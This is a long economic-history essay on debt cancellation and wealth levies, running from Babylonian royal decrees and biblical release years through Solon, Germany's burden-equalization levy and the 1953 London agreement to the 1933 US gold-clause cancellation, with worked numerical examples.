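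The 1949 law charged most owners 3 percent of their taxable wealth a year, and owners of rental and family houses 2 percent. It also put a special levy of up to 15 percent on stocks of goods, aimed at firms that had hoarded before the currency reform. Together with a charge on mortgage debtors, these levies raised nearly 6.3 billion DM in three years, which Hauser puts at about 2.5 percent of national income. They paid for emergency support, housing and furniture, but not for lost property. The committee that drafted the main law, dated 14 August 1952, met 116 times before reporting to the Bundestag, the West German parliament.

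### Half of everything, over thirty years

The law imposed a levy of 50 percent on the net wealth that each person or company had owned on 21 June 1948, the day after the currency reform. *Übersicht über das Lastenausgleichsgesetz* (2023), a paper by the German parliament's research service (Wissenschaftliche Dienste des Deutschen Bundestages), sets out the terms. People with net wealth of up to 25,000 DM could deduct 5,000 DM, and the deduction shrank to nothing at 35,000 DM. Owners who had suffered war losses paid less. Everyone paid in equal quarterly instalments, including interest, until 31 March 1979.

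Two tax judgments published by the legal publisher Haufe provide the figures for an example. A landlord whose only property was a mortgage-free block of flats with an assessed value of 100,000 DM would have owed a levy of 50,000 DM. According to one of the judgments, from 1960, the quarterly instalment for rental housing was 1.1 percent of that debt. The landlord would therefore have paid 550 DM a quarter, or 2,200 DM a year, which is 2.2 percent of the assessed value.

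Suppose the flats bring in 6,000 DM in 1952, after upkeep. The levy's yearly instalment of 2,200 DM takes 37 percent of this income, which is painful but does not force a sale. If the income then grows by 4 percent a year, it reaches about 16,600 DM in 1978, and the unchanged instalment takes only 13 percent of it.

The total burden was also much lighter than half the property's value. Thirty years of payments at 2,200 DM a year come to 66,000 DM, but a payment due in 1979 costs an owner less than the same payment due in 1949. At 5 percent interest, the whole series was worth about 34,000 DM in 1949, or a third of the assessed value. The assessments also used 1935 property values. If the building would have sold for 200,000 DM, the nominal 50 percent levy cost the landlord about a sixth of its market value.

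Business owners paid more. The 1960 case concerned an estate of flats and part of a sanatorium, and its figures imply a quarterly rate of about 1.7 percent of the levy owed on the business part. On business assets assessed at 100,000 DM, that is 3,400 DM a year. Discounted at 5 percent, these payments do come to about half of the assessed value. Growth made these payments easier to bear too. Total receipts from the wealth levy were 1.5 billion DM in 1953 and still 1.3 billion in 1977, when the economy was several times larger.

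The debt depended on what someone had owned on a single past date, so the owner could not reduce it by investing less, hiding new profits or moving them abroad. A firm owed the same amount however much it grew. The drawback was that it still owed the full amount if it shrank, unless the tax office granted relief for hardship. Owners could pay off the debt early at a large discount.

The instalments also made the levy easier to defend in court. In 1963 a Finnish landlord argued that Germany was confiscating half of his property. The Federal Fiscal Court, in a judgment that Haufe reproduces, replied that owners did not have to hand over half their property. It held that the levy was a tax, not an expropriation, because it fell on all owners alike and they could normally pay it from the yield of their wealth. The court said the levy's aim was to help people hurt by the war, not to redistribute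 property.

A separate levy fell on people whose debts had shrunk in the currency reform. The homeowner whose mortgage fell from 10,000 RM to 1,000 DM in 1948 now owed the other 9,000 DM to the state, on the interest and repayment terms of the old mortgage. The borrower's total debt was therefore still 10,000 DM, though the bank was owed only 1,000 DM of it. Firms paid on the amount by which their gains as debtors exceeded their losses as creditors. A factory owner who gained 36,000 DM on a loan and lost 28,050 DM on a bank balance would owe 7,950 DM.

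House owners had already faced something similar. After 1923 the state taxed them each year to recover part of what they had gained from inflation, and in 1943 the Nazi government made them pay ten years' worth of the tax at once to end it.

### What the losers received

Pensions and other regular support took the largest share of the money, a little under half, because many claimants were too old or ill to start again. At first, nearly a million people drew the means-tested pension. Younger claimants could get loans to set up a business, a farm or a home.

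For furniture and other household goods, a single person received between 1,200 and 1,800 DM, depending on which class their former income and wealth put them in. A couple with two children in the lowest class received 1,700 DM, about four months' gross pay for an average worker in 1957. Payments varied by class because the law was meant to partly restore people's old position as well as meet their needs.

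Compensation for lost houses, farms and businesses made the compromise between justice and need explicit. Hauser gives the scale as it stood in 1961:

| Assessed loss (RM) | Rate | Compensation (DM) |
|---|---|---|
| 4,800 | 100% | 4,800 |
| 10,000 | 80% | 8,000 |
| 50,000 | 40% | 20,000 |
| 100,000 | 25% | 25,000 |
| Just over 1,000,000 | 6.5% | about 65,000 |

A smallholder could in principle recover everything, while a large landowner recovered only a token amount. Like the levy, the scale used 1935 tax values, and officials raised the farmland values by a third because they were especially low. Expellees often had no documents, so expert commissions relied on witnesses to establish what a farm in Silesia had been worth.

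Paying the claims took years. They earned 4 percent simple interest from 1953, so someone with a claim of 8,000 DM who waited until 1965 received 11,840 DM. If building costs rose at their 1950 to 1990 average of 4.85 percent a year, construction that cost 8,000 DM in 1953 would have cost about 14,100 DM by 1965. Offices had settled most of the smaller claims by the early 1970s, but some payments continued until 2003. The delay made the levy bearable for owners but hurt the people it was meant to help, some of whom died before they were paid.

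Savers got the least attention. Expellees who had left bank accounts behind received the same 6.5 percent that West German savers had got in 1948. A 1953 law then raised the total to 20 percent for money already held at the start of 1940. A saver with 10,000 RM in both 1940 and 1948 went from 650 DM to 2,000 DM. A saver who had only 4,000 RM of that in 1940 got 20 percent on the 4,000 and 6.5 percent on the 6,000 saved during the war. This favoured old savings over wartime earnings, some of which came from profiteering, but it also disadvantaged ordinary workers who had saved their wages because the shops were empty. The extra payments for old savings cost 4.6 billion DM, out of 115 billion DM in transfers by 2001.

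The levies on owners covered less than half of the cost. Hauser puts their share at about two fifths, and the Wissenschaftliche Dienste des Deutschen Bundestages cite an estimate of one third. The ordinary wealth tax contributed another 14 billion DM, and most of the rest came from general taxation, which the expellees also paid.

### How much did the levy take from the rich?

For a long time nobody measured the levy's effect on the distribution of wealth. Albers and colleagues did so in their study of German wealth since 1895. For most of that period they used wealth tax records, which covered only the better-off, but in detail. For the years after 1990 they combined household surveys with lists of the very rich. They converted the values in the tax records to market prices and compared the wealth at the top with their estimates of total private wealth.

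The richest 1 percent owned close to half of all private wealth in 1895 and 27 percent in 2018. Nearly all of the fall happened between 1914 and 1952. Changes in asset prices, including losses from hyperinflation, caused most of the decline during and after the First World War. In the Depression, falling share prices and bankruptcies cut their share by about 7 percentage points, more than the 1952 levy did.

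To separate the causes, Albers and colleagues estimated what the top share would have been without each event. From 1953, owners could deduct what they still owed on the levy from their taxable wealth, so the tax records show how much of the debt fell on each wealth class. Albers, Bartels and Schularick's *Data Appendix for Wealth and its distribution in Germany, 1895-2018* (2022) explains how they added these debts back, allocated part of the companies' levies to rich shareholders, and recalculated the share.

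| Event, 1934 to 1952 | Effect on the top 1% share (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Post-war levies | −3.0 |
| Bombing | −2.2 |
| Persecution of Jewish Germans | −1.0 |
| Wartime taxes on business and real estate | −1.0 |
| Seizure and dismantling of plant | −0.8 |
| Deaths of soldiers | −0.8 |
| Arrival of expellees | +0.8 |
| Asset prices and the currency reform | +0.2 |
| Sum of the estimates | −7.8 |
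| Observed change | −10.7 |

(Deaths and migration matter because they change how many households make up 1 percent.) The levies reduced the share of the rich more than any other single factor, about as much as bombing and dismantling combined. The currency reform, which had wiped out the savings of so many people, did not reduce that share and may have raised it slightly.

The 3-point estimate counts the value of all future instalments as wealth already lost in 1952 and does not track what owners later earned or saved. Albers and colleagues also point out that a levy on scarce capital must have affected investment in the 1950s, an effect their method ignores. Almost 3 points of the observed fall remain unexplained. The top share also fell sharply in France and Britain, which did not have this law, though both had wartime taxes and price shocks. Still, the West German share stayed near 24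 percent until reunification, so the rich did not regain their lost share as the economy grew.

### Integration or restoration

Hauser agrees with the official verdict that the scheme integrated the newcomers, but also thinks it rebuilt much of the pre-war distribution of wealth, because people who had owned more received more. The second claim looks too strong on Hauser's own figures. Compensation for lost property was worth about 19 percent of household wealth in 1950, but the payments came slowly, and even with 4 percent interest added they amounted to only about 4 percent of household wealth by the late 1980s. That is too little to restore the pre-war distribution, especially as people with the largest losses were compensated at the lowest rates. The lenient terms for fortunes that had survived the war probably did more to preserve the old distribution.

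The levy took 3 percentage points of national wealth from 1 percent of households, a large amount, and they paid it without mass sales of property or a visible flight of capital. Critics who call the levy too small are right, however, that its headline rate was misleading. Legal scholars have described it as a slight burden overall, and it was especially light for owners of rental housing.

It is harder to establish whether the law itself reconciled the losers. Hauser cites the legal scholar Wolfgang Rüfner and the historian Constantin Goschler, who found that expellees still lagged behind other West Germans at the end of the 1950s and attribute more of their progress to the boom than to the law. Election results are consistent with Hauser's favourable verdict. A party for expellees won 23 percent in the northern state of Schleswig-Holstein in 1950 and entered the national government in 1953,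 but by 1957 it had lost all its seats in the Bundestag. Jobs surely explain much of that decline. But the claimants had also had ministers, a seat in the negotiations and a legal right to payment. In 1925, by contrast, a party that had campaigned for the creditors voted to give them a quarter of what they thought they were owed. In *Shouldering the Burdens of Defeat* (1999), Hughes treats the long argument over burden equalization as part of how West Germans came to accept their new democracy, even though hardly anyone got everything they had asked for.

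## Cancelling debts by decree in the ancient world

West Germany took four years to agree on compensation and almost three decades more to collect the levies that helped pay for it. Kings in Mesopotamia, roughly modern Iraq, cancelled debts by proclamation and gave most lenders nothing in return. They also cancelled debts repeatedly, so lenders had to plan for the next cancellation in a way that nobody in Germany quite had to.

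The custom existed by about 2400 BC, when Entemena, ruler of the Sumerian city of Lagash, cancelled interest-bearing grain loans. Historians know most such decrees only from passing mentions in letters, contracts and the names that Mesopotamians gave to years. The best-preserved text comes from Ammisaduqa, one of Hammurabi's successors, who ruled Babylon from 1646 to 1626 BC.

### What Ammisaduqa cancelled

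In his first year Ammisaduqa proclaimed a *misharum*, an act of equity, which J. J. Finkelstein translated in *The Edict of Ammisaduqa* (1969). Anyone who had lent barley or silver at interest to "an Akkadian or an Amorite", the two main peoples of the kingdom, could no longer collect, and the loan document became void. Lenders who had forced debtors to pay in or after the last month of the previous king's final year had to refund the money or be put to death.

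The usual interest rate was 20 percent on silver loans and 33⅓ percent on barley loans, according to the Assyriologist Klaas Veenhof's *Law and Trade in Ancient Mesopotamia and Anatolia* (2020). A farmer who borrowed 300 litres of barley would owe 400 at the harvest. If the harvest failed and the lender added the unpaid interest to the debt, the farmer would owe 533 litres a year later and 711 the year after that, a debt the decree cancelled in full.

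Commercial loans stayed in force, so a trader who had received silver, barley or goods for a business journey or joint venture still had to repay. Ammisaduqa gave no reason, but it was probably because traders borrowed to make a profit, while poor farmers borrowed to eat until the harvest. Cancelling traders' debts would have given a windfall to people who were not in distress, and merchants would have been slower to finance the next journey. However, if the contract added interest once the agreed term had run out, the trader owed only the original sum.

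The exemption gave lenders a reason to pass off ordinary loans as something else. Some recorded a loan as a sale or a deposit and kept taking interest. If the debtor brought witnesses to prove that it was a loan, the document was void. Others kept the document and insisted that the barley they had lent was an advance for trade. The witnesses then testified before a god, and a lender caught lying owed the debtor six times the loan, or was put to death if he could not pay. For a barley loan at the usual rate, lying would be profitable on average only if the chance of conviction was below about 18 percent, even ignoring the fear of execution.

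Debtors who could not pay often handed over themselves, their wives or their children to work for the lender. Ammisaduqa freed these people if they were citizens of seven named cities and districts, including Uruk and Isin. A slave born in the debtor's household stayed a slave, even if pledged for the same kind of debt, because the king meant only to restore free people to their former position. Under Hammurabi's earlier laws, family members working off a debt went free after three years without needing a decree.

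### Who lost and why the king gained

The Babylonian word for a merchant, *tamkarum*, also meant a moneylender, because merchants had silver to lend. Women who kept taverns lent beer and barley, and Ammisaduqa barred them from collecting too. Temples also lent, and some contracts specify "the interest of Shamash", the sun god, which was 20 percent. The economist Michael Hudson describes in *Debt Forgiveness in the Bronze Age* how palaces leased out land through officials and other middlemen, who could become creditors of the farmers below them.

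The palace was itself a large creditor. At least eight of the edict's 22 paragraphs deal with arrears that shepherds, porters, tavern keepers and others owed to the crown. Merchants sometimes took over these claims. Suppose a shepherd owes the palace 10 shekels of silver, and a merchant agrees to pay the palace that amount and collect it from the shepherd. If the king cancels only the shepherd's debt, the merchant loses 10 shekels. Ammisaduqa had such merchants swear that they had received nothing from the debtor, then deducted the uncollected amount from what they owed the palace, so the palace bore the loss.

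Private lenders got no such relief. But many were probably lending their own grain and silver, so the losses fell only on them. A modern debt jubilee would also have to deal with the depositors and pensioners whose money lenders use.

A king had practical reasons to take the farmers' side. A man working off a debt in a creditor's fields could not farm crown land, pay the palace its share of the crop or serve in the army. Veenhof points out that rulers recruited their soldiers, labourers, tenants and clerks from the general population. When Hammurabi's son Samsu-iluna came to the throne, he explained in a letter that he wanted to strengthen the people who owed dues to the crown. Ammisaduqa threatened governors with death if they forced soldiers' households to work for pay on the harvest or other jobs. Many of the arrears owed to the palace were uncollectable anyway, so the king lost little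 by cancelling them, while private lenders bore much of the cost of keeping his taxpayers free.

### How often, and how well enforced

Hudson has done much to interest modern readers in these decrees. In *Modern (Mis)interpretations Of Clean Slates* (2024), he argues that Mesopotamian rulers understood what economists have since forgotten, that debts grow by compound interest whatever the debtor can afford and, if left unchecked, disrupt landholding and the state's revenue. On this view, rulers cancelled debts routinely to prevent that disruption. Hudson thinks sceptics project a modern, creditor-minded economics onto the Bronze Age.

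He counts about thirty general cancellations between 2400 and 1400 BC, which is few for a thousand years and several kingdoms, but scribes must have recorded others on tablets now lost. Finkelstein thought that kings issued decrees at the start of their reigns and then at intervals of seven or more years. Simonetti (2022), in *The Edicts of Debt Remission*, also treats a decree on accession as customary and calls it a political tool. The intervals could be long. Ammisaduqa remitted certain arrears dating back to the previous general remission, which his father had granted about 17 years earlier.

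Assyriologists have also long argued about whether anyone obeyed the edicts. Lemche's *Andurārum and Mišarum* (1979) treats their application as a separate problem, and Olivier's *The Effectiveness of the Old Babylonian Mēšarum Decree* (1986) is devoted to the question. The best evidence that the edicts mattered comes from private letters. In about 1700 BC, Sherum-ili borrowed a few shekels, each worth about a month's wage, and pledged his field. The creditor took the entire harvest. Under Hammurabi's laws, Sherum-ili could have claimed whatever was left after the debt, interest and costs. Instead, his patron wrote to the creditor, reminded him that the new king had ordered lenders to return what they had collected, and told him to give the barley back. Veenhof notes that letters regularly appeal to such royal decrees, while none of the known letters or court records of the period appeals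 to Hammurabi's laws.

Lenders took the decrees seriously too. Some contracts include a statement that the parties made them "after the royal decree". A decree applied only to existing debts, so the phrase protected new loans from cancellation.

Recovering land was harder than getting free of debt. The surviving Babylonian edicts do not mention the return of land, but court records show that people used royal decrees to get back fields and houses they had been forced to sell, though they had to sue to do so. According to Moore (2020), in *Redemption in the Old Babylonian Period*, Rim-Sin, king of the southern city of Larsa, ordered such returns at least three times. Moore identifies one of these orders, or a close copy, on a tablet that its first editor had taken for a school exercise. Buyers had to return houses, orchards and fields in full, but someone who had built a house on a ruined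 plot they had bought could keep it by handing over another ruined plot.

The surviving cases probably overstate compliance, because they come from people who could afford to sue or had a patron who could write. There is little evidence about everyone else. The frequency of the decrees may mean that cancellation worked well enough to be worth repeating, or that it left the causes of debt in place and farmers soon had to borrow again.

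Kings announced these measures with some ceremony when they took the throne or conquered a city, and boasted of them in the names they gave to years. They plainly wanted to be popular. Their motive would hardly have mattered to a farmer whose children came home, and Veenhof sees no reason for cynicism about it, since a measure can serve both the palace and the poor.

### Release by the calendar

The Hebrew Bible sets debt relief on a fixed schedule instead of leaving it to the king. Deuteronomy 15 requires creditors to release their loans to fellow Israelites every seventh year, the sabbatical year, though they may still collect from foreigners. Leviticus 25 adds the Jubilee, after 49 years, when land returns to the families that sold it and Israelites who sold themselves into service go free.

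The Hebrew word for this freedom, *derōr*, is related to the Babylonian *andurarum*, another name for the effect of a royal decree. *An Amargi for America* (2022), a talk on the radio series Academic Minute, translates *derōr* as debt amnesty. That seems too narrow for Leviticus, which deals more with land and people than with loans. Veenhof interprets the Babylonian term as a return to an earlier, proper state of affairs, which fits both land and people.

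There is no good evidence that anyone ever kept a Jubilee, and many economists and theologians regard it as an ideal. The Bible does describe a one-off release much like the Babylonian ones. In Jeremiah 34, while a Babylonian army threatens Jerusalem, King Zedekiah has the people free their Hebrew slaves. When the army withdraws for a time, the owners take the slaves back.

More evidence survives of the seventh-year release. In the book of Nehemiah, the people of Jerusalem promise to observe it. In a debt note from about 55 AD, found in a cave near the Dead Sea, the borrower promises to repay even in a year of release, which suggests that at least some people still followed the rule.

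Leviticus makes a fixed date workable for land by requiring the buyer to pay according to the number of harvests left before the Jubilee. A field with forty harvests to go therefore costs ten times as much as one with four, and the buyer is in effect taking a lease. The legislators knew that a fixed date for cancelling loans could discourage lending as it approached. Deuteronomy warns the Israelite against the "base thought" of refusing a poor neighbour because the seventh year is near. It commands him to give readily and promises that God will bless his work in return.

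### What a lender has to charge

The difficulty is easy to state as a sum. Suppose a lender could earn a return r on money that is certain to come back. If p is the probability that the state cancels the debt before the borrower repays, a loan of 1 at interest rate i returns 1 + i with probability 1 − p and nothing with probability p. The lender breaks even against the safe alternative when

(1 − p)(1 + i) = 1 + r

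Dividing both sides by 1 − p and subtracting 1 gives i = (r + p)/(1 − p). With a safe return of 5 percent and a 5 percent chance of cancellation, the lender has to charge 1.05/0.95 − 1, or 10.5 percent. If the chance rises to 50 percent, the rate becomes 1.05/0.5 − 1, or 110 percent.

| Return if repayment were certain | Rate needed at p = 5% | Rate needed at p = 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 5.3% | 100% |
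| 5% | 10.5% | 110% |
| 20% (Babylonian silver rate) | 26.3% | 140% |
| 33⅓% (Babylonian barley rate) | 40.4% | 167% |

The formula assumes the lender loses everything in a cancellation, cares only about the average result and faces no other risk. Real lenders would probably want a higher rate. Higher rates also cause more borrowers to default, which raises the required rate further.

On these figures, lenders could bear a small, irregular risk of cancellation. One cancellation in 17 years is a chance of about 6 percent a year. If that was typical of Babylon, a lender who charged 33⅓ percent on barley for a year would still have earned about 25 percent on average, before losses from bad harvests. The customary rates may already have included a premium for the risk of cancellation. Lenders could also anticipate some cancellations, because an old or sick king meant that a new reign was likely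 soon, and probably a new decree with it.

Lending changes when everyone knows the cancellation date in advance. If cancellations came at random once every seven years on average, p would be one in seven for a one-year loan, and a lender who only wanted to break even on average would charge 16.7 percent at any time. With a fixed date, a one-year loan made early in the cycle carries no risk of cancellation, but one made a month before the release is certain to be void when it falls due. In that case p is 1, the left side of the equation is zero, and no interest rate is high enough. Lenders therefore stop making three-year loans three years before the date. Even a loan due shortly before the release becomes risky, since a borrower who can stall for a few weeks will owe nothing.

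Biblical law also forbade Israelites to charge one another interest, so i had to be zero, and a lender could not ask for even the 5.3 percent that would offset a small risk. Deuteronomy promised lenders a divine blessing instead, but by the first century BC this was apparently not enough incentive to lend.

### Hillel's prosbul

According to the Mishnah, a collection of Jewish law from about 200 AD, the sage Hillel saw that people were refusing to lend to one another. They were breaking the commandment to help the poor because another commandment, also meant to help the poor, required debts to be cancelled. Hillel responded with a document called the prosbul.

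Hillel's workaround relied on a gap in the rule. Deuteronomy commands that "your hand" shall release the debt, and an early commentary, *Sifre Deuteronomy*, takes this to exclude debts that a lender has handed over to a court. Handing over every loan document would have been a nuisance, so Hillel let the lender make a declaration instead. In the wording the Mishnah preserves, the creditor tells named judges in a named place that he will collect whatever anyone owes him, whenever he wishes, and the judges or witnesses sign at the bottom. The seventh year then does not cancel the debts, and p in the formula returns to zero.

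Later rabbis found this uncomfortable, because Hillel seemed to have abolished a biblical law with a legal document. One defence, in the Babylonian Talmud's tractate *Gittin*, is that by Hillel's time the release of debts was only a rabbinic extension of the original duty, so a rabbi was free to set it aside. The prosbul changed who benefited. People who needed a loan in the sixth or seventh year could get one again, but those already in debt lost the release unless their lender had neglected the paperwork. Babylonian lenders who disguised their loans to protect them from cancellation risked death. The rabbis let lenders protect their loans openly, perhaps because there was no palace to gain taxes from freed farmers and no other way to get the poor fed.

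### Solon cancels the debts and leaves the land

Athens had a single cancellation, which later Greeks remembered as the start of their political freedom. In the early sixth century BC, poor Athenians pledged their own bodies as security for loans. Creditors could seize defaulters and keep them as slaves or sell them abroad, and some parents sold their children, as Plutarch describes in his *Life of Solon*. The poor began to organize, seeking a leader who would free the debtors, redistribute the land and change the form of government. In about 594 BC the Athenians chose Solon as their leader because both rich and poor trusted him.

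According to Aristotle's *Athenian Constitution*, Solon cancelled debts "public and private" and prohibited loans secured on the borrower's person. Athenians called the measure the *seisachtheia*, the shaking off of burdens. Solon refused to redistribute the land, so he wiped out nominal claims but left real ones in place. The cancellation therefore did not change the wealth of landowners with no loans outstanding or labourers with no debts.

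Anyone who knew early of a gap that size could profit from it. While still preparing the law, Solon told three friends, Conon, Cleinias and Hipponicus, that he would cancel debts but leave the land alone. Plutarch reports that they immediately borrowed large sums and bought great estates. When the decree came out, they kept the land and owed nothing. They needed to know both parts of the plan, because if Solon had also divided the land, they would have lost the estates. The planners of the 1948 German reform worked in an isolated barracks to prevent this kind of leak.

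The story may be untrue. Aristotle wrote more than two and a half centuries after the event, and he knew two versions. Solon's supporters said that his friends had tricked him, while his enemies said that he had shared in the profits. Aristotle thought the second version unlikely because Solon could have made himself tyrant and chose not to. Plutarch adds that Solon had lent out five talents of his own, a large sum, and lost it under his own law. The friends' names are also those of families that were prominent in Athenian politics two centuries later, so an opponent of those families could have invented the story.

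Even the cancellation is open to some doubt. Plutarch cites the historian Androtion, who believed that Solon only lowered interest and made the currency lighter. By his account, the mina, a unit of money, went from 73 drachmas to 100, and debtors paid the same number of lighter drachmas. That would have cut debts by 27 percent, much like the conversions at unequal rates in modern Germany. But Athens probably minted no coins until decades after Solon, so Androtion may have projected later practices onto Solon's time. The only witness from the time is Solon. In his surviving verses, he says he freed people enslaved at home. He also says he brought back others who had wandered so long that they no longer spoke the Athenian dialect, but he doesn't explain how he got them back or who paid.

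Plutarch records that Solon at first pleased neither the poor, who had wanted land, nor the rich, who had wanted their money. But his ban on debt bondage lasted. It made lending somewhat riskier, because creditors could no longer seize borrowers, but it was a known rule and lenders could adjust to it. The debt cancellation set a more dangerous precedent. A government that promises not to repeat a seizure may later gain by breaking the promise, and lenders know this. Economists call this problem time inconsistency. Athenians seem to have worried about it. According to a speech by Demosthenes, jurors in the fourth century BC swore not to allow a cancellation of private debts or a redistribution of land.

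## Cancelling debts when banks and pension funds are the creditors

Private lenders in Babylon mostly bore the cost of a debt cancellation themselves. Most lenders today are banks and funds that lend other people's money, so anyone who wants to cancel debts has to ask whose savings funded the loans.

### A 10 percent loss at a bank

Take a bank that has lent 100 million. It owes 80 million to depositors and 12 million to a pension fund that bought its bonds. The remaining 8 million is equity, the shareholders' stake, which absorbs losses before anyone else has to. If the state cancels a tenth of the loans, the bank has assets of 90 million and debts of 92 million. The shareholders lose everything, and 2 million of the loss is still left over. The government can settle the bill in several ways:

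| Loss in millions | Investors bear it | State covers what equity cannot | State repays the bank in full |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shareholders | 8 | 8 | 0 |
| Pension fund | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Depositors | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Taxpayers | 0 | 2 | 10 |

Depositors lose nothing in the first column only because the bank also has bondholders, who here take losses before them. If the bank had raised all 92 million from deposits, the depositors or their insurer would lose the 2 million. The pension fund loses a sixth of what it lent, and more if it also owns shares in the bank. Its members then get smaller pensions, or an employer who promised them fixed pensions has to cover the shortfall. Someone whose mortgage the state cancels may therefore bear part of the loss through a smaller pension.

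Covering the gap of 2 million would leave the bank with no equity, so it still couldn't resume lending. To restore the old ratio of 8 percent, it needs another 7.2 million from new shareholders or the state. Even a loss that the bank survives can reduce lending. After a 5 percent loss, it has 3 million of equity, which at 8 percent supports only 37.5 million of loans. It must either raise 4.6 million from investors who have just watched the state cancel some of its assets, or stop lending and call in loans.

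Hudson and Goodhart argue in *Could/should Jubilee debt cancellations be reintroduced today?* (2018) that there is almost no category of debt that governments can still simply annul, because cancelling mortgages or government bonds would immediately bankrupt the banks, pension funds and investment trusts that hold them. This is right for large categories, but a bank with 8 percent equity could survive losing a category that made up 3 percent of its loans.

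Unlike commercial banks and pension funds, a central bank can't run out of its own money, so it could bear the loss if the government debt it holds were cancelled. But the state owns the central bank, so the cancellation would leave the public sector's net debt essentially unchanged. Hudson and Goodhart think it could also badly damage confidence that the central bank will keep prices stable.

### When lenders gain by forgiving

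In the cases so far, cancelling a debt only transfers wealth to the borrower from someone else. That changes if the debt is so large that new investment would mainly benefit the existing creditors, a situation economists call debt overhang.

Suppose a firm owes 100 but will earn only 60. Its owners could raise earnings to 90 by spending 20 on a new machine, for a profit of 10. But the lenders would take all 90, so the owners don't buy the machine, and the lenders collect 60. If the lenders cut the debt to 65, the owners can spend the 20 and keep 25 of the earnings. The owners gain 5, and the lenders collect 65 instead of 60. Any new debt between 60 and 70 leaves both sides better off.

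The lenders may still fail to agree on a reduction. If ten lenders have each lent 10 and nine cut their claims to 6.5, the firm owes 68.5, its owners still invest, and the tenth lender gets the full 10. Each lender would therefore prefer to hold out while the others cut their claims, so a law or court order that binds all of them can make lenders as a group richer.

This works only for a debtor who can't pay in full and has something worthwhile to invest in. If the firm were going to earn 150, cutting its debt would just move money from the lenders to the owners. Lenders who think earnings might recover by luck also have a reason to wait.

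### America cancels its gold clauses

The largest case of forced debt forgiveness between private parties may have been in the United States. After the Civil War, when a gold dollar was worth more than a paper dollar, lenders began to write gold clauses into their contracts. These typically promised payment in gold coin of the weight and fineness in force at signing. *The U.S. Debt Restructuring of 1933* (Edwards, Longstaff and Garcia Marin, 2015) cites the government's estimate that such clauses covered $100 billion of private debt and $20 billion of public debt, compared with national income of about $66 billion.

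President Franklin Roosevelt took the dollar off gold in April 1933 to raise prices, especially for farmers. Congress cancelled gold clauses on 5 June 1933, and by January 1934 Roosevelt had raised the official price of gold by 69%, from $20.67 to $35 an ounce. Had the clauses still applied, someone who owed $100 under one would have owed $169, while still earning ordinary dollars. That would have added $69 billion to private debts alone, more than a year's national income.

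Edwards and colleagues put the investors' loss at 41 percent, measured in gold. But consumer prices in 1935 were still about a fifth lower than in 1929, so someone who lent money in 1929 and was repaid in paper dollars in 1935 could buy more with them than with the dollars originally lent. Banks also had no loss to cover on their books, because a $100 loan still brought in $100. Congress had cancelled an increase in the debts, which harms a bank much less than cancelling the debts themselves.

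Creditors sued, and in the U.S. Supreme Court case *Norman v. Baltimore & Ohio Railroad Co*, a bondholder demanded $38.10 for a railway bond's $22.50 interest coupon. The bondholder's lawyers argued that Congress objected to gold clauses only because there were so many, and would have left them alone if they had covered just a million dollars. On 18 February 1935, the Court ruled five to four that private contracts are always subject to Congress's power over money. The judges accepted that the number of clauses mattered, because railways, cities and states received all their income in the new dollars and making them pay by the old standard would have dislocated the economy.

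The judges treated the government's own bonds differently. According to Edwards and colleagues, the majority held that Congress could not constitutionally break a promise it had made when borrowing. But private citizens could no longer own gold, so a bondholder paid in gold would have had to sell it back at $20.67 an ounce. The majority concluded that the bondholder had suffered no damage and was owed nothing. Justice McReynolds, writing for the four dissenters, called the result confiscation and the repudiation of national obligations.

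### What the markets made of the ruling

If debt overhang was a real problem, lenders to shaky companies should have welcomed losing the case. Chicago Booth's *Is It Better to Forgive than Receive?* describes how the economist Randall Kroszner tested this using share and bond prices from the days around the ruling. Shares in companies with debt rose 5 percent, compared with 3.5 percent for companies without any. The most indebted and lowest-rated companies gained most.

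Corporate bonds rose too, by 0.89 percent on average, although their holders had just lost the right to $1.69 for every dollar of debt. Bonds of low-rated companies rose more than those of safe ones. Government bonds with gold clauses fell, and nobody doubted that the government could have paid the extra amount. This contrast is the best evidence for Kroszner's explanation, because forgiveness seems to have helped lenders only where full payment might have bankrupted the borrower.

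But the 0.89 percent gain is small, and investors had probably half expected the government to win. Shares in companies without debts also jumped, so some of the rise must reflect general relief that the dispute was over.

Congress cancelled the extra debt in June 1933, but for twenty months firms couldn't be sure that the cancellation would stand, and the dispute did harm while it lasted. Gomes, Kilic and Plante, writing on the economics site VoxEU, compared all listed American industrial firms between 1930 and 1936 by how much gold-clause debt they had. The more exposed firms cut investment in 1933 and 1934 and paid more to shareholders, as the overhang theory predicts. Large firms with plenty of cash did the same, so a shortage of credit can't be the whole explanation. Gomes and colleagues attribute about a third of the fall in listed firms' investment in those two years to the gold clauses.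 After the ruling the exposed firms reversed course, and by the end of 1936 the difference had largely gone.

Lenders hardly punished the government. Edwards and colleagues found that investors applied for 5.2 times as much Treasury debt as was on offer in the three years before the cancellation, and 5.9 times as much in the three years after. The change was not significant after adjusting for the size and type of each issue. When one large wartime bond issue came up for early repayment, holders swapped 91 percent of it for new bonds without a gold clause. Yields on British, French and Swiss dollar bonds fell almost to zero within months, which shows that investors did move some money to safety. Edwards and colleagues suggest that investors saw the American default as excusable in a depression. It may also have helped that most Treasury debt belonged to Americans, who could no longer legally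 hoard gold instead.

Kroszner thinks the United States succeeded where Argentina failed in 2002 because it treated all gold clauses alike, acted once and had an independent court. Argentina also had to rewrite the deposits and loans already on its banks' books, which would be harder for any government.

### Half of Germany's foreign debt

West Germany's 1948 currency reform dealt with domestic claims but left the country's foreign debts unsettled, including bonds sold abroad in the 1920s and postwar American aid. In London in 1953, the creditor countries agreed to cut the total from roughly 30 billion DM to about 15 billion. Guinnane, in *Financial Vergangenheitsbewältigung* (roughly, "coming to terms with the financial past"), notes that the agreement also gave the debtors much longer to pay and postponed some payments until Germany reunified.

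The creditors tied the remaining payments to German trade. Germany was to pay out of its export surpluses, and payments could not exceed 3 percent of export earnings. If exports came to 20 billion DM, it would owe at most 600 million DM that year. Creditor countries therefore had a reason to buy German goods.

*LDC Debt*, a paper on the debts of developing countries, shows that linking payments to a debtor's output gives the debtor less reason to invest, because creditors take part of the gain. Payments tied to something the debtor can't control, such as a world commodity price, avoid this problem. The German cap was probably too low to do much harm, since Germany kept 97 percent of any extra export earnings.

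*The economic consequences of the 1953 London Debt Agreement* (Galofré-Vilà, Meissner and colleagues, 2019) compares categories of German public spending before and after the agreement and finds that social spending per person rose significantly faster than the rest. It also uses a synthetic control, a weighted mixture of comparison cases chosen to behave like Germany before the agreement, to estimate that overall public spending might have been 17 percent lower without the debt relief. The paper suggests that the agreement also helped Germany build up dollar reserves, keep inflation low and make its currency fully convertible.

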